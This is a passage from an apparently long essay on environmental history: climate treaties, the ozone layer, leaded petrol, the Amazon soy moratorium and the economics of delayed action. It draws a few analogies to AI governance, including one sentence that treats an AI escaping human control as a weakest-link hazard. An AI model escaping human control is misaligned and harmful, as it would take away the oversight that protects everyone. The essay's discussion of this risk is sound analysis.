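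A cautious government can join a climate agreement but can't stop its successor from leaving. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries from limits, and in 2001 President George W. Bush abandoned Kyoto. In 2011 Canada gave notice that it would leave Kyoto too. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. It withdrew again in January 2026, as Inside Climate News reported in *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. That month President Donald Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention. UNEP estimated in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) that the second departure from Paris would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in its warming projections.

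### Cheap solar power and the hopeful reading

Encouragingly, though, projected warming has fallen since governments signed the Paris Agreement. The world was then heading for about 4°C, according to Dawn. Scoop's *UN emissions report* puts UNEP's 2019 estimate at 3.2°C, even if every country kept its pledge. By 2026 UNEP expected 2.8°C under existing policies, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) gives 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges.

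A drop in projected warming from 4°C to 2.8°C in about a decade is significant, particularly because it makes the most destructive outcomes much less likely. But some of the drop comes from a change in UNEP's method, which Inside Climate News says accounted for a third of the 0.3°C improvement between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The projection with pledges has since risen slightly from the 2.3 to 2.5°C given in the 2025 edition.

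Much of the real improvement comes from cheap technology. Every time the world's total production of solar panels has doubled, the price has fallen by roughly 20%, as manufacturers used less material and ran bigger factories. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price to about 11% of where it started (0.8¹⁰). The International Renewable Energy Agency found that between 2010 and 2023 the cost of electricity fell by about 90% for new solar plants and about 70% for new onshore wind farms. The cost of large battery storage fell by nearly 90%.

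Such a curve depends on somebody buying the expensive early panels. Japan subsidised them for rooftops in the 1990s. A German law of 2000 guaranteed anyone with a panel a high price for its electricity for twenty years, and German households paid for this through their bills. Chinese companies, with their government's help, then built factories to meet the demand. Germany emitted less than 4% of the world's fossil CO2 at the time, so closing all its power stations would have made little difference to the global total. By making panels cheaper, it changed what was profitable even in countries that had not agreed to cut emissions.

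Germany's spending on solar power is probably the strongest evidence in environmental history for the cautious-coalition argument. Other countries did free-ride on it, but they did so by buying cheap panels, as the spending was meant to let them do. China now produces 32% of fossil emissions and accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid. Worldwide, these technologies offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the last decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. UNEP says that solar and wind have continually beaten even the most optimistic forecasts, and its *New report highlights five reasons for hope in the climate fight* (2026) suggests that several clean technologies may be close to becoming the normal choice.

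High early prices only partly excuse the delay. Second Thoughts argues that the public would never have accepted today's clean-energy mandates at 1970s prices, so perhaps governments were waiting until they could afford to act. But the price of solar power fell largely because people bought panels, so a government that had started buying in 1979 would have reached cheap solar power sooner. Nobody knows how much sooner, because better materials and cheaper electronics from other industries also lowered the price.

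### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular refrigerants because they don't burn, poison people or react with much of anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained that because nothing destroys CFCs near the ground, they drift upwards for years until strong sunlight breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

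Manufacturers called the theory unproven. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. World use fell for a while, then rose again because factories used more CFCs in foam, air conditioning and electronics. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone loss as a global problem, according to the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2025), but did not require any cuts.

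Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this hole. On 16 September 1987, before its cause was settled, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs. A couple of weeks later, an American research expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. Governments later amended the protocol to phase out these CFCs completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

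Action on ozone came much faster than action on climate change, partly because a small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so there were few people to persuade. DuPont, which made about a quarter of them, had opposed regulation for a decade but came round to international limits in 1986. CFCs were a minor part of its business, and it expected to be good at making the replacements, whereas an oil company asked to give up oil would be giving up its main business.

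Governments also had a self-interested reason to control CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares the Montreal Protocol on ozone with the Kyoto Protocol on climate. It cites US government estimates from the 1980s that controlling CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than a trillion dollars, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, even if no other country joined in. On those figures, the United States should have acted even without a treaty, and the treaty increased its net benefit. Sunstein's estimates for greenhouse gases gave the United States no such reason to accept Kyoto.

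Some countries still had an incentive to stay out of the treaty and sell CFCs to everyone else. To counter this, the treaty barred members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling to them, so a country that stayed out lost customers and then suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that paid the added cost of switching. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes how UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the fund's projects. Every country eventually joined, including those that had argued in the 1980s that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for it.

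Even so, the harm has continued for decades after the rule took effect. The main CFCs survive in the air for roughly fifty to a hundred years, and old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak them. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole. The 2022 scientific assessment for the Montreal Protocol projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. If the Antarctic date holds, recovery there will have taken about 77 years from when the treaty came into force. The full 2026 edition of the assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

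Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) covers research suggesting that space debris and leaks of CFC-like chemicals used as raw materials could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. There has also been cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The violation was caught and corrected only because scientists had kept measuring the gas after its production was supposed to have stopped.

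Someone who looked only at the latest ozone measurements could easily misread the trend. The 2025 ozone hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, bigger than North America, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Weather explains the difference, and NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole, says the long-term recovery is still on track.

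The treaty came before the point of no return, in the sense that the ozone layer is recovering. NASA scientists later simulated a world without it and found that about two-thirds of the planet's ozone would have gone by 2065. But luck played a part, because caution had nothing to do with industry's choice of chlorine for its refrigerants. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine instead, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. By his reckoning, the world would then have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, when nobody would have been measuring for it. The same treaty would have come too late.

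The treaty also had a side effect, because the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced many CFCs spare the ozone layer but trap heat. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too, and WMO reports that 164 parties have ratified the change, which should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The existing treaty and its experts helped a great deal, because nobody had to start again from a first warning.

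### Leaded petrol

In 1921, Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who later led the invention of CFCs, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Knocking happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment, and it wastes power. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Alcohol also stopped knocking, but anyone could make it and no company could patent it.

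In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing fumes from the lead compound added to petrol, some of them hallucinating violently, and dozens more fell ill. New York City, Philadelphia and the state of New Jersey stopped sales. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that, if sales resumed, lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger.

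A government committee spent about seven months examining drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason for a ban, but warned that wider and longer use might give a different result, and urged the government to pay for further study. The government didn't, and the companies that made and sold leaded petrol funded most of the research for the next forty years. Much of it took place in the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, who was also their medical adviser. Kehoe argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, and that critics had to prove damage before anyone restricted the product. Because his laboratory produced most of the evidence, critics rarely had much they could use.

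An outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, overturned Kehoe's view. Patterson needed clean samples to measure the age of the Earth and kept finding lead on everything. In 1965 he published evidence that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount. Kehoe had mistaken the level in people who had all grown up around lead for a normal one.

The first big cuts in leaded petrol owed as much to engineering as to health. Car makers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s to meet limits on other pollutants, and lead ruins a converter, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency also issued a health rule in 1973, which a court upheld in 1976 after makers of lead additives sued. Between 1976 and 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, closely following the fall in sales of leaded petrol.

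By then two generations had grown up with leaded petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million living Americans had harmful levels of lead in their blood as small children, and that lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points. Later rules could not undo that harm for someone born in Los Angeles in 1960, but they could still protect later generations.

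Other countries followed slowly. When UNEP started a campaign against leaded petrol in 2002, 117 countries still used it. The last company making the additive pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country selling leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning and 45 years after a court upheld the American rule.

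### Are these cases typical?

Three famous cases are a small sample, but the European Environment Agency collected many more in its two-volume study *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, from 2001, has fourteen case histories, including asbestos, overfishing, mad cow disease and the gases that damage ozone. The second, from 2013, adds about twenty, including leaded petrol and climate change.

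Long delays are common in both volumes. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. The 2001 volume gives a projection of some 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years from exposure that had already happened. Some governments moved faster. Boat owners used to paint hulls with tributyltin, a chemical that keeps barnacles off but turned out to ruin oysters. In the late 1970s, oyster beds failed in Arcachon Bay, where the farmers had a business to lose and could see the boats, and France banned the paint on small boats in 1982.

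The three cases look typical of the collection, but the collection leans towards cases where action was slow, as any list of famous disasters does. Its editors were looking for lessons, so they mostly chose hazards where officials had missed or ignored a warning.

The resulting error can be large. In an invented example, governments fix 80 of 100 hazards after 5 years and the other 20 after 50 years, so the true average delay is 14 years. If historians write up all 20 slow cases but only 4 of the quick ones, their average is (20 × 50 + 4 × 5) ÷ 24, or 42.5 years, about three times the true figure. Anyone who quotes an average delay from a collection like this is making some version of the same mistake.

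Thalidomide is a rare case where the benefit of acting early is visible, because other countries show what would have happened otherwise. A German company began selling the drug in 1957, and doctors prescribed it for morning sickness. It caused severe deformities in roughly 10,000 babies around the world, including in Germany and Britain. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept refusing to approve it because she found the evidence of safety inadequate. Only a small number of American babies were affected, mostly through trial samples. The law gave Kelsey an advantage over Yandell Henderson, who had to argue against leaded petrol when it was already on sale. She could keep thalidomide off the market until the company showed that it was safe.

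Case studies are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out hazards that nobody has recognised yet, and some of those may have the longest delays of all. Anyone collecting cases in 1960 would have left out leaded petrol, which most officials then considered safe. Including climate change also biases any average downwards, because its effect lag is still growing. The two biases might cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to.

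Comparing governments within each case avoids much of this trouble, since it doesn't depend on how historians chose their cases. The gap between the first cautious government acting and the last one following was 26 years for tributyltin paint, from the French ban in 1982 to a worldwide ban in 2008. For CFCs it was 32 years, from the American spray-can ban to the end of the phase-out in poorer countries. For leaded petrol it was at least 45 years.

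The harm from that gap depends on the hazard. American children benefited from the rule on leaded petrol straight away, regardless of what Algeria did, because most of the lead from a car's exhaust settles near the road. CFCs from any country damage the ozone layer over every country, so the early spray-can bans slowed the damage but couldn't protect even the countries that passed them. Late movers matter even more in a weakest-link problem, where a single one can cause the disaster. If an AI that escapes human control is dangerous to everybody, the relevant date from the history of leaded petrol is 2021 rather than 1976.

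## What happened when companies and governments agreed to stop deforestation?

Governments were mainly responsible for phasing out CFCs and leaded petrol. Deforestation is a closer test of the cautious-coalition argument because companies organised themselves, gave up some business and tried to make their suppliers do the same. Soy traders in the Brazilian Amazon kept an agreement like this for nearly twenty years. To judge how much difference they made, we need some idea of when countries stop losing forest without such agreements.

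### The forest transition

In 1992 the geographer Alexander Mather used the name "forest transition" for a pattern in European history. A country clears its forest for centuries, then the losses stop and the forest starts to grow back. *Forest transitions* (Rudel, Coomes and colleagues, 2005) describes two ways this happens. In some places, economic growth creates jobs off the land, farmers abandon their fields and trees return by themselves. In others, wood becomes so scarce that governments and landowners start planting trees.

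Forests can recover by either route without anyone heeding a warning, but recovery tends to come late. Forest cover began to grow again in Denmark only after it had fallen to 4% of the land, and in Scotland after it had fallen to 5%, according to *Whither the Forest Transition?* (Rudel, Meyfroidt and colleagues, 2019). When governments stepped in, it was usually after a scare. Switzerland passed a law to restore its mountain forests in 1876, after floods in the 1830s, the 1850s and 1868. Britain began paying landowners to plant trees after submarine warfare in the First World War showed that it couldn't rely on importing the timber that held up its coal mines.

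Across twenty countries with reliable data, the later a country stopped losing forest, the more it had left. Forest cover stopped shrinking at 17% in China, 21% in India and 29% in Vietnam. The 2019 review attributes this pattern partly to learning, since East Asian officials knew about the earlier floods in Europe and America. This is a hopeful sign that governments can learn from disasters elsewhere, although a country that started with more forest could show the same pattern without having learned anything.

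Forest covered about 43% of Vietnam in 1943. *Forest transition in Vietnam and its environmental impacts* (2008) reports that cover fell to a low of 25 to 31% in the early 1990s, then recovered to 32 to 37% by about 2000. Patrick Meyfroidt and Eric Lambin estimated in 2009 that, by importing wood, Vietnam had moved logging equal to about 39% of the regrowth to other countries. Roughly half of those imports were illegal.

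Trees that grow back store carbon and hold soil in place, but the 2005 study found that forest transitions do little for biodiversity. A country can therefore regain its forest too late to save many of the species that lived there.

Brazil had cleared only about a sixth of its Amazon forest by 2006, so a lasting halt would come at a much earlier stage of deforestation than Denmark's did. That might still be too late. Thomas Lovejoy and Carlos Nobre suggested in 2018 that clearing 20 to 25% of the Amazon could dry out the region and turn much of the remaining forest into savanna.

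### The soy traders' promise

In the spring of 2006 the campaign group Greenpeace published a report linking three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to Amazon deforestation. Greenpeace also targeted McDonald's, whose European restaurants sold chicken fed on Amazon soy. McDonald's and other large customers then pressed the traders. By July, two Brazilian trade associations had announced the Amazon Soy Moratorium, a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. Their members handled about 90% of the soy grown there. They kept renewing the ban and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

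The companies made their promise only a few months after the report, probably mainly because there were so few of them. Greenpeace had to embarrass a few traders whose customers had famous brands to protect, rather than persuade thousands of farmers.

The traders, campaigners and government agencies formed a working group to check compliance. Each year the group mapped the soy fields and compared them with the government's satellite record of forest clearing. It used a public land registry to identify the owner of each suspect field, and visited some of the fields. Farms that had planted soy on land cleared after the cut-off date (originally July 2006, later July 2008) went on a list that traders had to consult before buying. The monitoring covered 98% of the Amazon's soy area in 2018/19, according to Rausch, in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium*, though it assessed only clearings larger than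 25 hectares. Because the government already paid for the satellite record, the traders could start checking quickly and cheaply.

### How much forest did it save?

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) reports that in the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%, although the soy area had grown by 13,000 square kilometres. Farmers were planting on old pasture instead. In the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, where the moratorium didn't apply, between 11 and 23% of each year's new soy still replaced natural vegetation.

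These figures show that farmers mostly obeyed the moratorium, but they can't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2006, such as changes in crop prices and policing. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate that effect in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*. The moratorium applied in the Amazon but not in the Cerrado, and it should have mattered mainly where soil and climate suit soy. The researchers therefore followed about 280,000 points of forest from 2002 to 2016 and compared them by region and suitability for soy at the same time.

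In the Amazon, the yearly rate of clearing fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. In the Cerrado, which the moratorium did not cover, the difference was 0.42 points, so something else was discouraging clearing on soy land there. Subtracting the Cerrado figure from the Amazon figure leaves 0.56 points. In the full model, which fits all the data together, the moratorium's estimated effect is 0.66 points, give or take 0.32.

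This amounts to about 35% less clearing on soy-suitable land than there would otherwise have been, or 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved in ten years, with a margin of error of 9,000 either way.

The moratorium's effect varied with enforcement, which makes the result more convincing because a general fall in soy prices would not have produced that pattern. Clearing fell most, by 1.53 points, where farms were in the land registry and the working group was monitoring. The moratorium had no detectable effect where farms were unregistered and the working group didn't monitor, and registration by itself did nothing either.

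### Where the clearing went

Leakage happens when a harmful activity moves from places or firms under a rule to those outside it. A farmer who can't sell soy from cleared Amazon land might clear savanna instead, or buy pasture from a rancher who then cuts down forest elsewhere.

Heilmayr and colleagues looked for leakage and found little. Clearing on soy land in the Cerrado did not rise faster near the Amazon border than farther away, and soy farmers did not start clearing more forest for other uses. But this border comparison would miss leakage that spread evenly across the Cerrado or to another country, and the researchers acknowledge they can't rule out such distant effects.

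Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, used an economic model to trace those effects through prices and trade. In their simulation, the moratorium prevented about 4,100 square kilometres of clearing between 2011 and 2016, but 53% of that clearing shifted elsewhere in Brazil. This leakage was large because only 10% of Brazil's forest lay in municipalities where the committed traders bought at least three-quarters of the soy. Only about 3% leaked abroad, mainly because American farmers made up the lost production on existing farmland.

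The simulation's reliability depends on its assumptions about how farmers respond to prices, whereas the statistical study used observed clearing. But the two don't really conflict, because the statistical study couldn't measure most of the leakage that the simulation predicts. The moratorium seems to have saved a substantial area of forest, though the net saving was perhaps half of the headline figure.

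### What Brazil's government did

In 2004, two years before the traders' promise, the federal government began its own plan against Amazon deforestation. The government used satellite monitoring to guide inspectors and created new reserves. It later restricted farm credit for landowners who broke forest rules and blacklisted the municipalities with the most clearing. The table gives the area cleared in each year ending in July, using Heilmayr and colleagues' figures for 2004, 2012 and 2019 and the Brazilian space agency's for the rest.

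| Year | Amazon forest cleared (square kilometres) | Federal enforcement | Soy moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,800 | New plan begins | None |
| 2006 | 14,300 | Strong | Announced in July |
| 2012 | 4,500 | Strong | In force |
| 2019 | 9,800 | Weakening | In force |
| 2021 | 13,000 | Weak | In force |
| 2025 | 5,800 | Restored | In force, under legal attack |

More than half of the fall in Amazon deforestation between 2004 and 2012 came before the traders announced their moratorium. Heilmayr and colleagues credit the moratorium with about a quarter of the decline on soy-suitable land. Its share of the decline across the whole Amazon must be smaller, because ranchers and land speculators clear forest too. Heilmayr and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that public policies cut Amazon deforestation by 54%. Lower crop prices also helped reduce deforestation.

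After 2012, clearing nearly tripled by 2021 and then fell by more than half, although the traders stayed in the moratorium throughout. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) dates the increase to the presidency of Jair Bolsonaro, whom critics widely accused of weakening environmental protection. The increase began before he took office, with clearing reaching about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018, but it sped up under him. Clearing dipped in 2022, his last year in office, and fell steeply after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to power in 2023. The moratorium hardly changed over this period, so it can't explain a swing of that size. At most, it kept soy from making the bad years worse.

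Government enforcement had many gaps, even in good years. Gibbs and colleagues found that officials had not blocked production on roughly half of the registered properties with large recent clearings. In the state of Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy farms had cleared forest illegally, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking the moratorium. This comparison makes the moratorium look better than it was, because the law covers a whole farm and the traders checked only the soy fields. But a farmer who cleared land illegally might settle with the authorities later, whereas the traders would refuse soy from that land indefinitely.

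### How the moratorium fell apart

Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of a property, but the moratorium allowed no clearing. Farmers' organisations had long complained that foreign companies were overruling Brazil's legislature. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, passed a law removing tax breaks from companies whose environmental standards were stricter than the law required. The state law took effect in 2026, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026).

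The traders were also accused of running a cartel. *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) reported that Brazilian authorities were investigating them under competition law for agreeing on what not to buy. Hanley and Rao have much the same suspicion about the AI companies' proposed slowdown. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared prices paid to farmers inside and outside the moratorium's area and found no systematic difference, which is evidence against price-fixing.

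In January 2026 the main trade association, which represents Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Louis Dreyfus and the Chinese state trader COFCO, withdrew from Brazil's soy moratorium. Other large companies also left. Any trader could have stayed by giving up the tax breaks. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reported that by July the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatories.

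On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws penalising companies that followed it were constitutional. O Tempo's *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja* (2026) reports that the court also closed the remaining cases, including the one at the competition authority. Traders can therefore legally revive the agreement, but they would lose money in Mato Grosso if they did. Most still have their own deforestation commitments, but without the shared list that made the moratorium easy to check.

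Rausch and colleagues project that the end of the moratorium will cause another 14,000 square kilometres of clearing over ten years, with an uncertainty of nearly half that amount. They derive this from the earlier estimate of the moratorium's effect, so it is no more reliable than that estimate. WWF paid for part of the research and, like Greenpeace, defended the moratorium in court. The researchers also argue that soy farmers have little to gain from the moratorium's end, since existing soy farms contain only about 600 square kilometres of forest that their owners could still clear legally. People who clear land to sell it have more to gain.

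Testing the projection will take years. Reader Supported News' *Amazon Deforestation at Eight-Year Low, Report Shows* (2026) covers figures from the first part of 2026, after the traders had left. The low fits the view that government enforcement matters more, but clearing usually picks up in the dry second half of the year, and landowners often graze cattle on cleared land before anyone plants soy there.

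### Beef and palm oil

Large meat-packers in the Amazon made a similar promise in 2009, with less success. Their direct suppliers cleared less forest, but the promises have had little effect on total deforestation. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* describes widespread cattle laundering, in which ranchers raise cattle on illegally cleared land and then sell them to a compliant ranch, which sells them to the meat-packer. Cattle are harder to monitor by satellite than soy fields because a calf may pass through several farms before slaughter. Soy traders had a milder version of this problem when they bought through intermediaries.

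By 2020, companies with about 83% of the palm oil refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia had promised to stop deforestation. In *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) conclude that economic conditions and public policy had reduced clearing everywhere in Indonesia, and that such promises had no additional effect. On plantations linked to mill owners with promises, yearly clearing for oil palm fell from 7.10% of the forest before 2013 to 0.48% in 2018–2020. On plantations linked to mill owners without promises, it fell from 7.12% to 0.62% over the same period, and the difference between the two falls was too small to distinguish from chance.

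That conclusion may be slightly too harsh. If most refiners refuse palm oil from cleared land, a plantation without a promise may also stop clearing so that it can still sell to them. The comparison would then miss part of the benefit. Even so, compliance alone is poor evidence that a promise changed anything, and the same is true of AI companies' promises.

### Promises by almost everyone

Governments and companies have also made much broader promises. In the 2014 New York Declaration on Forests, dozens of governments and companies, along with campaign groups, pledged to help halve the loss of natural forest by 2020 and end it by 2030. Five years later, a review found that the world was losing tree cover about 43% faster than before the declaration, though some of that loss came from fires and logging and not all of it was permanent. Brazil, which has more tropical forest than any other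 country, had not signed.

Brazil did sign the next pledge, made at the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021, in which more than 140 governments promised to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. Brazil's space agency had already finished a report showing the worst Amazon clearing in fifteen years, but the government published it only after the summit. Indonesia also signed, and within days its environment minister said it was "inappropriate and unfair" to force her country to reach zero deforestation by 2030. The declaration has no penalties for breaking it, so neither government risked much by signing.

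The Forest Declaration Assessment, an annual review by research and campaign groups, found in its 2025 edition that the world lost 81,000 square kilometres of forest to deforestation in 2024, 63% above the level needed to stay on track for the 2030 goal. Fires in that very hot year also helped push the loss of untouched tropical forest to a record. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which defines and measures deforestation differently, estimates that it averaged 109,000 square kilometres a year over the past decade, down from 176,000 in the 1990s. Much of that decline began before either declaration.

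In November 2025 Brazil hosted COP30, the UN climate summit, in the Amazonian city of Belém. More than ninety countries supported a roadmap for ending deforestation, but the final agreement left it out, and Brazil offered to prepare one outside the formal talks. Brazil also launched a fund to pay tropical countries for keeping forest standing. Governments promised about $6.7 billion of the $25 billion Brazil had hoped to raise from them.

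In 2023 the European Union adopted a law that bans the sale of soy, beef, palm oil, cocoa, coffee, rubber and wood products from land deforested after 2020, and requires importers to identify the plots where the goods were produced. Importers were supposed to comply from the end of 2024. After complaints from exporting countries and European businesses, the EU postponed this by a year, and in December 2025 it postponed it again, to 30 December 2026 for larger companies and mid-2027 for the smallest. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* warned that soy traders leaving the moratorium could have trouble with this law. In July 2026 Rausch and colleagues called the law "weakened and delayed".

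If the law does take effect, it could achieve more than the moratorium. Villoria and colleagues simulated a similar rule for 2011–2016 and found that it would have cut Brazil's total deforestation by 8.5% after leakage, about twice the moratorium's effect in the same model. They assumed that companies selling to Europe would apply the rule to all their sales. Traders might instead send compliant soy to Europe and the rest to China, which took 82% of Brazil's soy exports in 2017, compared with Europe's 9%.

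### What the soy traders had in their favour

Gibbs and colleagues attribute the moratorium's success partly to the small number of buyers, who also lent farmers money. A farmer turned away by the members had almost nobody else to sell to. In the Cerrado, companies with deforestation promises handle less than half of soy exports, so a farmer they turn away can often sell to another trader. The share of the market that joins an agreement matters much more than the number of companies.

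The rule was also easy to check. An outsider could use a satellite image and a date to tell whether a field complied. Checking compliance with Brazil's forest law required working out how much forest each farm was required to have and whether the owner had arranged to make up a shortfall elsewhere. Traders shared the cost of one list, and no member could gain an advantage by checking less carefully.

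Government support was essential, even though the promise was voluntary. The traders relied on public satellites and a public land registry. Federal enforcement covered the ranchers and speculators the traders couldn't reach. Heilmayr and colleagues doubt that companies could repeat the result where a government is unwilling or unable to help.

Finally, the large traders stayed in the moratorium for almost twenty years, although economists have general reasons to expect members to leave such agreements. They stayed under a president who opposed it and through several rises in the soy price. They left together when a state government imposed a tax penalty on members.

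## Why does action come late, and how large a coalition can hold?

Brazil's soy traders acted within months because Greenpeace had made deforestation immediately costly for a few companies. But for most people who cause environmental damage, restraint costs money now, while most of the benefit goes to other people many years later.

### Who pays, and when

Economists compare a future benefit with a present cost by discounting the benefit, which means counting it for less the further away it is. At a discount rate of 5% a year, preventing $100 of damage fifty years from now is worth about $9 today. At 1%, it is worth about $61. Economists have argued for decades about the right rate for climate change, but a politician who faces an election in three years may behave as if the rate were far higher than 5%. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) calls the result temporal free-riding,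 because people alive now enjoy cheap fossil fuel while people who can't vote yet will bear the damage.

Costs and benefits also fall unevenly among people alive today. A pollution rule might cost ten companies $100 million each and save 200 million people $10 each. The rule would be worth having, since it would cost $1 billion and save $2 billion. But each company would have good reason to hire lobbyists to fight it, and hardly anyone would spend an afternoon defending it to save $10. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain.

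This fits the environmental cases fairly well. The makers of leaded petrol were well organised, unlike the children who breathed the lead. The French oyster farmers, by contrast, were a compact group and got their ban quickly. Delay tends to be shorter when a well-organised group or company expects to gain from the rule, as DuPont did from restrictions on CFCs. A government can sometimes create such a group, as Germany did when its subsidies gave solar manufacturers a market.

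### Damage that builds up first

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air like water in a bath. If the tap runs twice as fast as the drain, turning it down by a quarter still leaves the bath filling. The warming in any year depends mostly on total emissions to date, and only slightly on that year's emissions. Voters who pay for a modest cut will therefore still see the damage get worse, and may conclude that the cut was pointless.

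Slow accumulation also hides a problem while it is still easy to fix. Suppose people notice a harm only when it reaches an eighth of the disastrous level, three doublings short of disaster. If it doubles every twenty years, they have sixty years left, which is enough for even a fairly slow government to act. If it doubles every two years, they have six, which is less than the United States took to deal with leaded petrol even after officials had accepted the problem.

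### Manufactured doubt

Exxon's scientists could forecast global warming before its damage was visible. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared sixteen temperature forecasts that company scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with what happened. Between 63 and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists did. Exxon's scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

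In public, Exxon exaggerated the uncertainties, disparaged climate models and claimed not to know whether human influence on the climate could be detected. This differed from what its own scientists had found. Five of the twelve documents containing the forecasts were published scientific papers, so Exxon was not keeping a secret from other scientists. Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the forecasts against measured temperatures.

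Spreading doubt is an easy way to delay action because it works even if nobody is convinced that the danger is false. A voter who thinks the experts are evenly divided will reasonably want to wait. Nobody knows how many years this added to the recognition lag. Doubt can't explain the whole delay, though, because governments accepted the danger in 1992 and yearly fossil CO2 emissions have since risen by about two-thirds.

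### A perfect moral storm?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *Paris in a Stormy Climate* that climate change is a "perfect moral storm" in which several of these causes combine. In his account, nations leave the burden to one another, each generation leaves it to the next, and humans leave it to the rest of nature. Existing institutions and theories, including standard economics, are poorly suited to all three problems. People in power are then strongly tempted to deceive themselves, and they settle for "shadow solutions", which look like progress but mostly protect decision-makers.

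The problem between generations is the hardest to fix by bargaining. If one country pollutes another, the victim can retaliate or offer a deal, but people living in 2100 can do neither. Each new generation is also tempted to leave the harm to later ones, so a change of leaders doesn't end the problem. Gardiner expects such problems to become more common and lists artificial intelligence among the likely examples, alongside nuclear waste and soil erosion.

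Some of Gardiner's critics accept most of his diagnosis. Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz say that his storm metaphor makes failure sound rare, when diplomacy normally fails at problems this difficult. Gardiner largely agrees and has dropped the word "unusual" from his description. Matthias Fritsch thinks Gardiner should give capitalism a bigger part. Gardiner answers that the Soviet bloc, which was hardly capitalist, also treated its environment badly.

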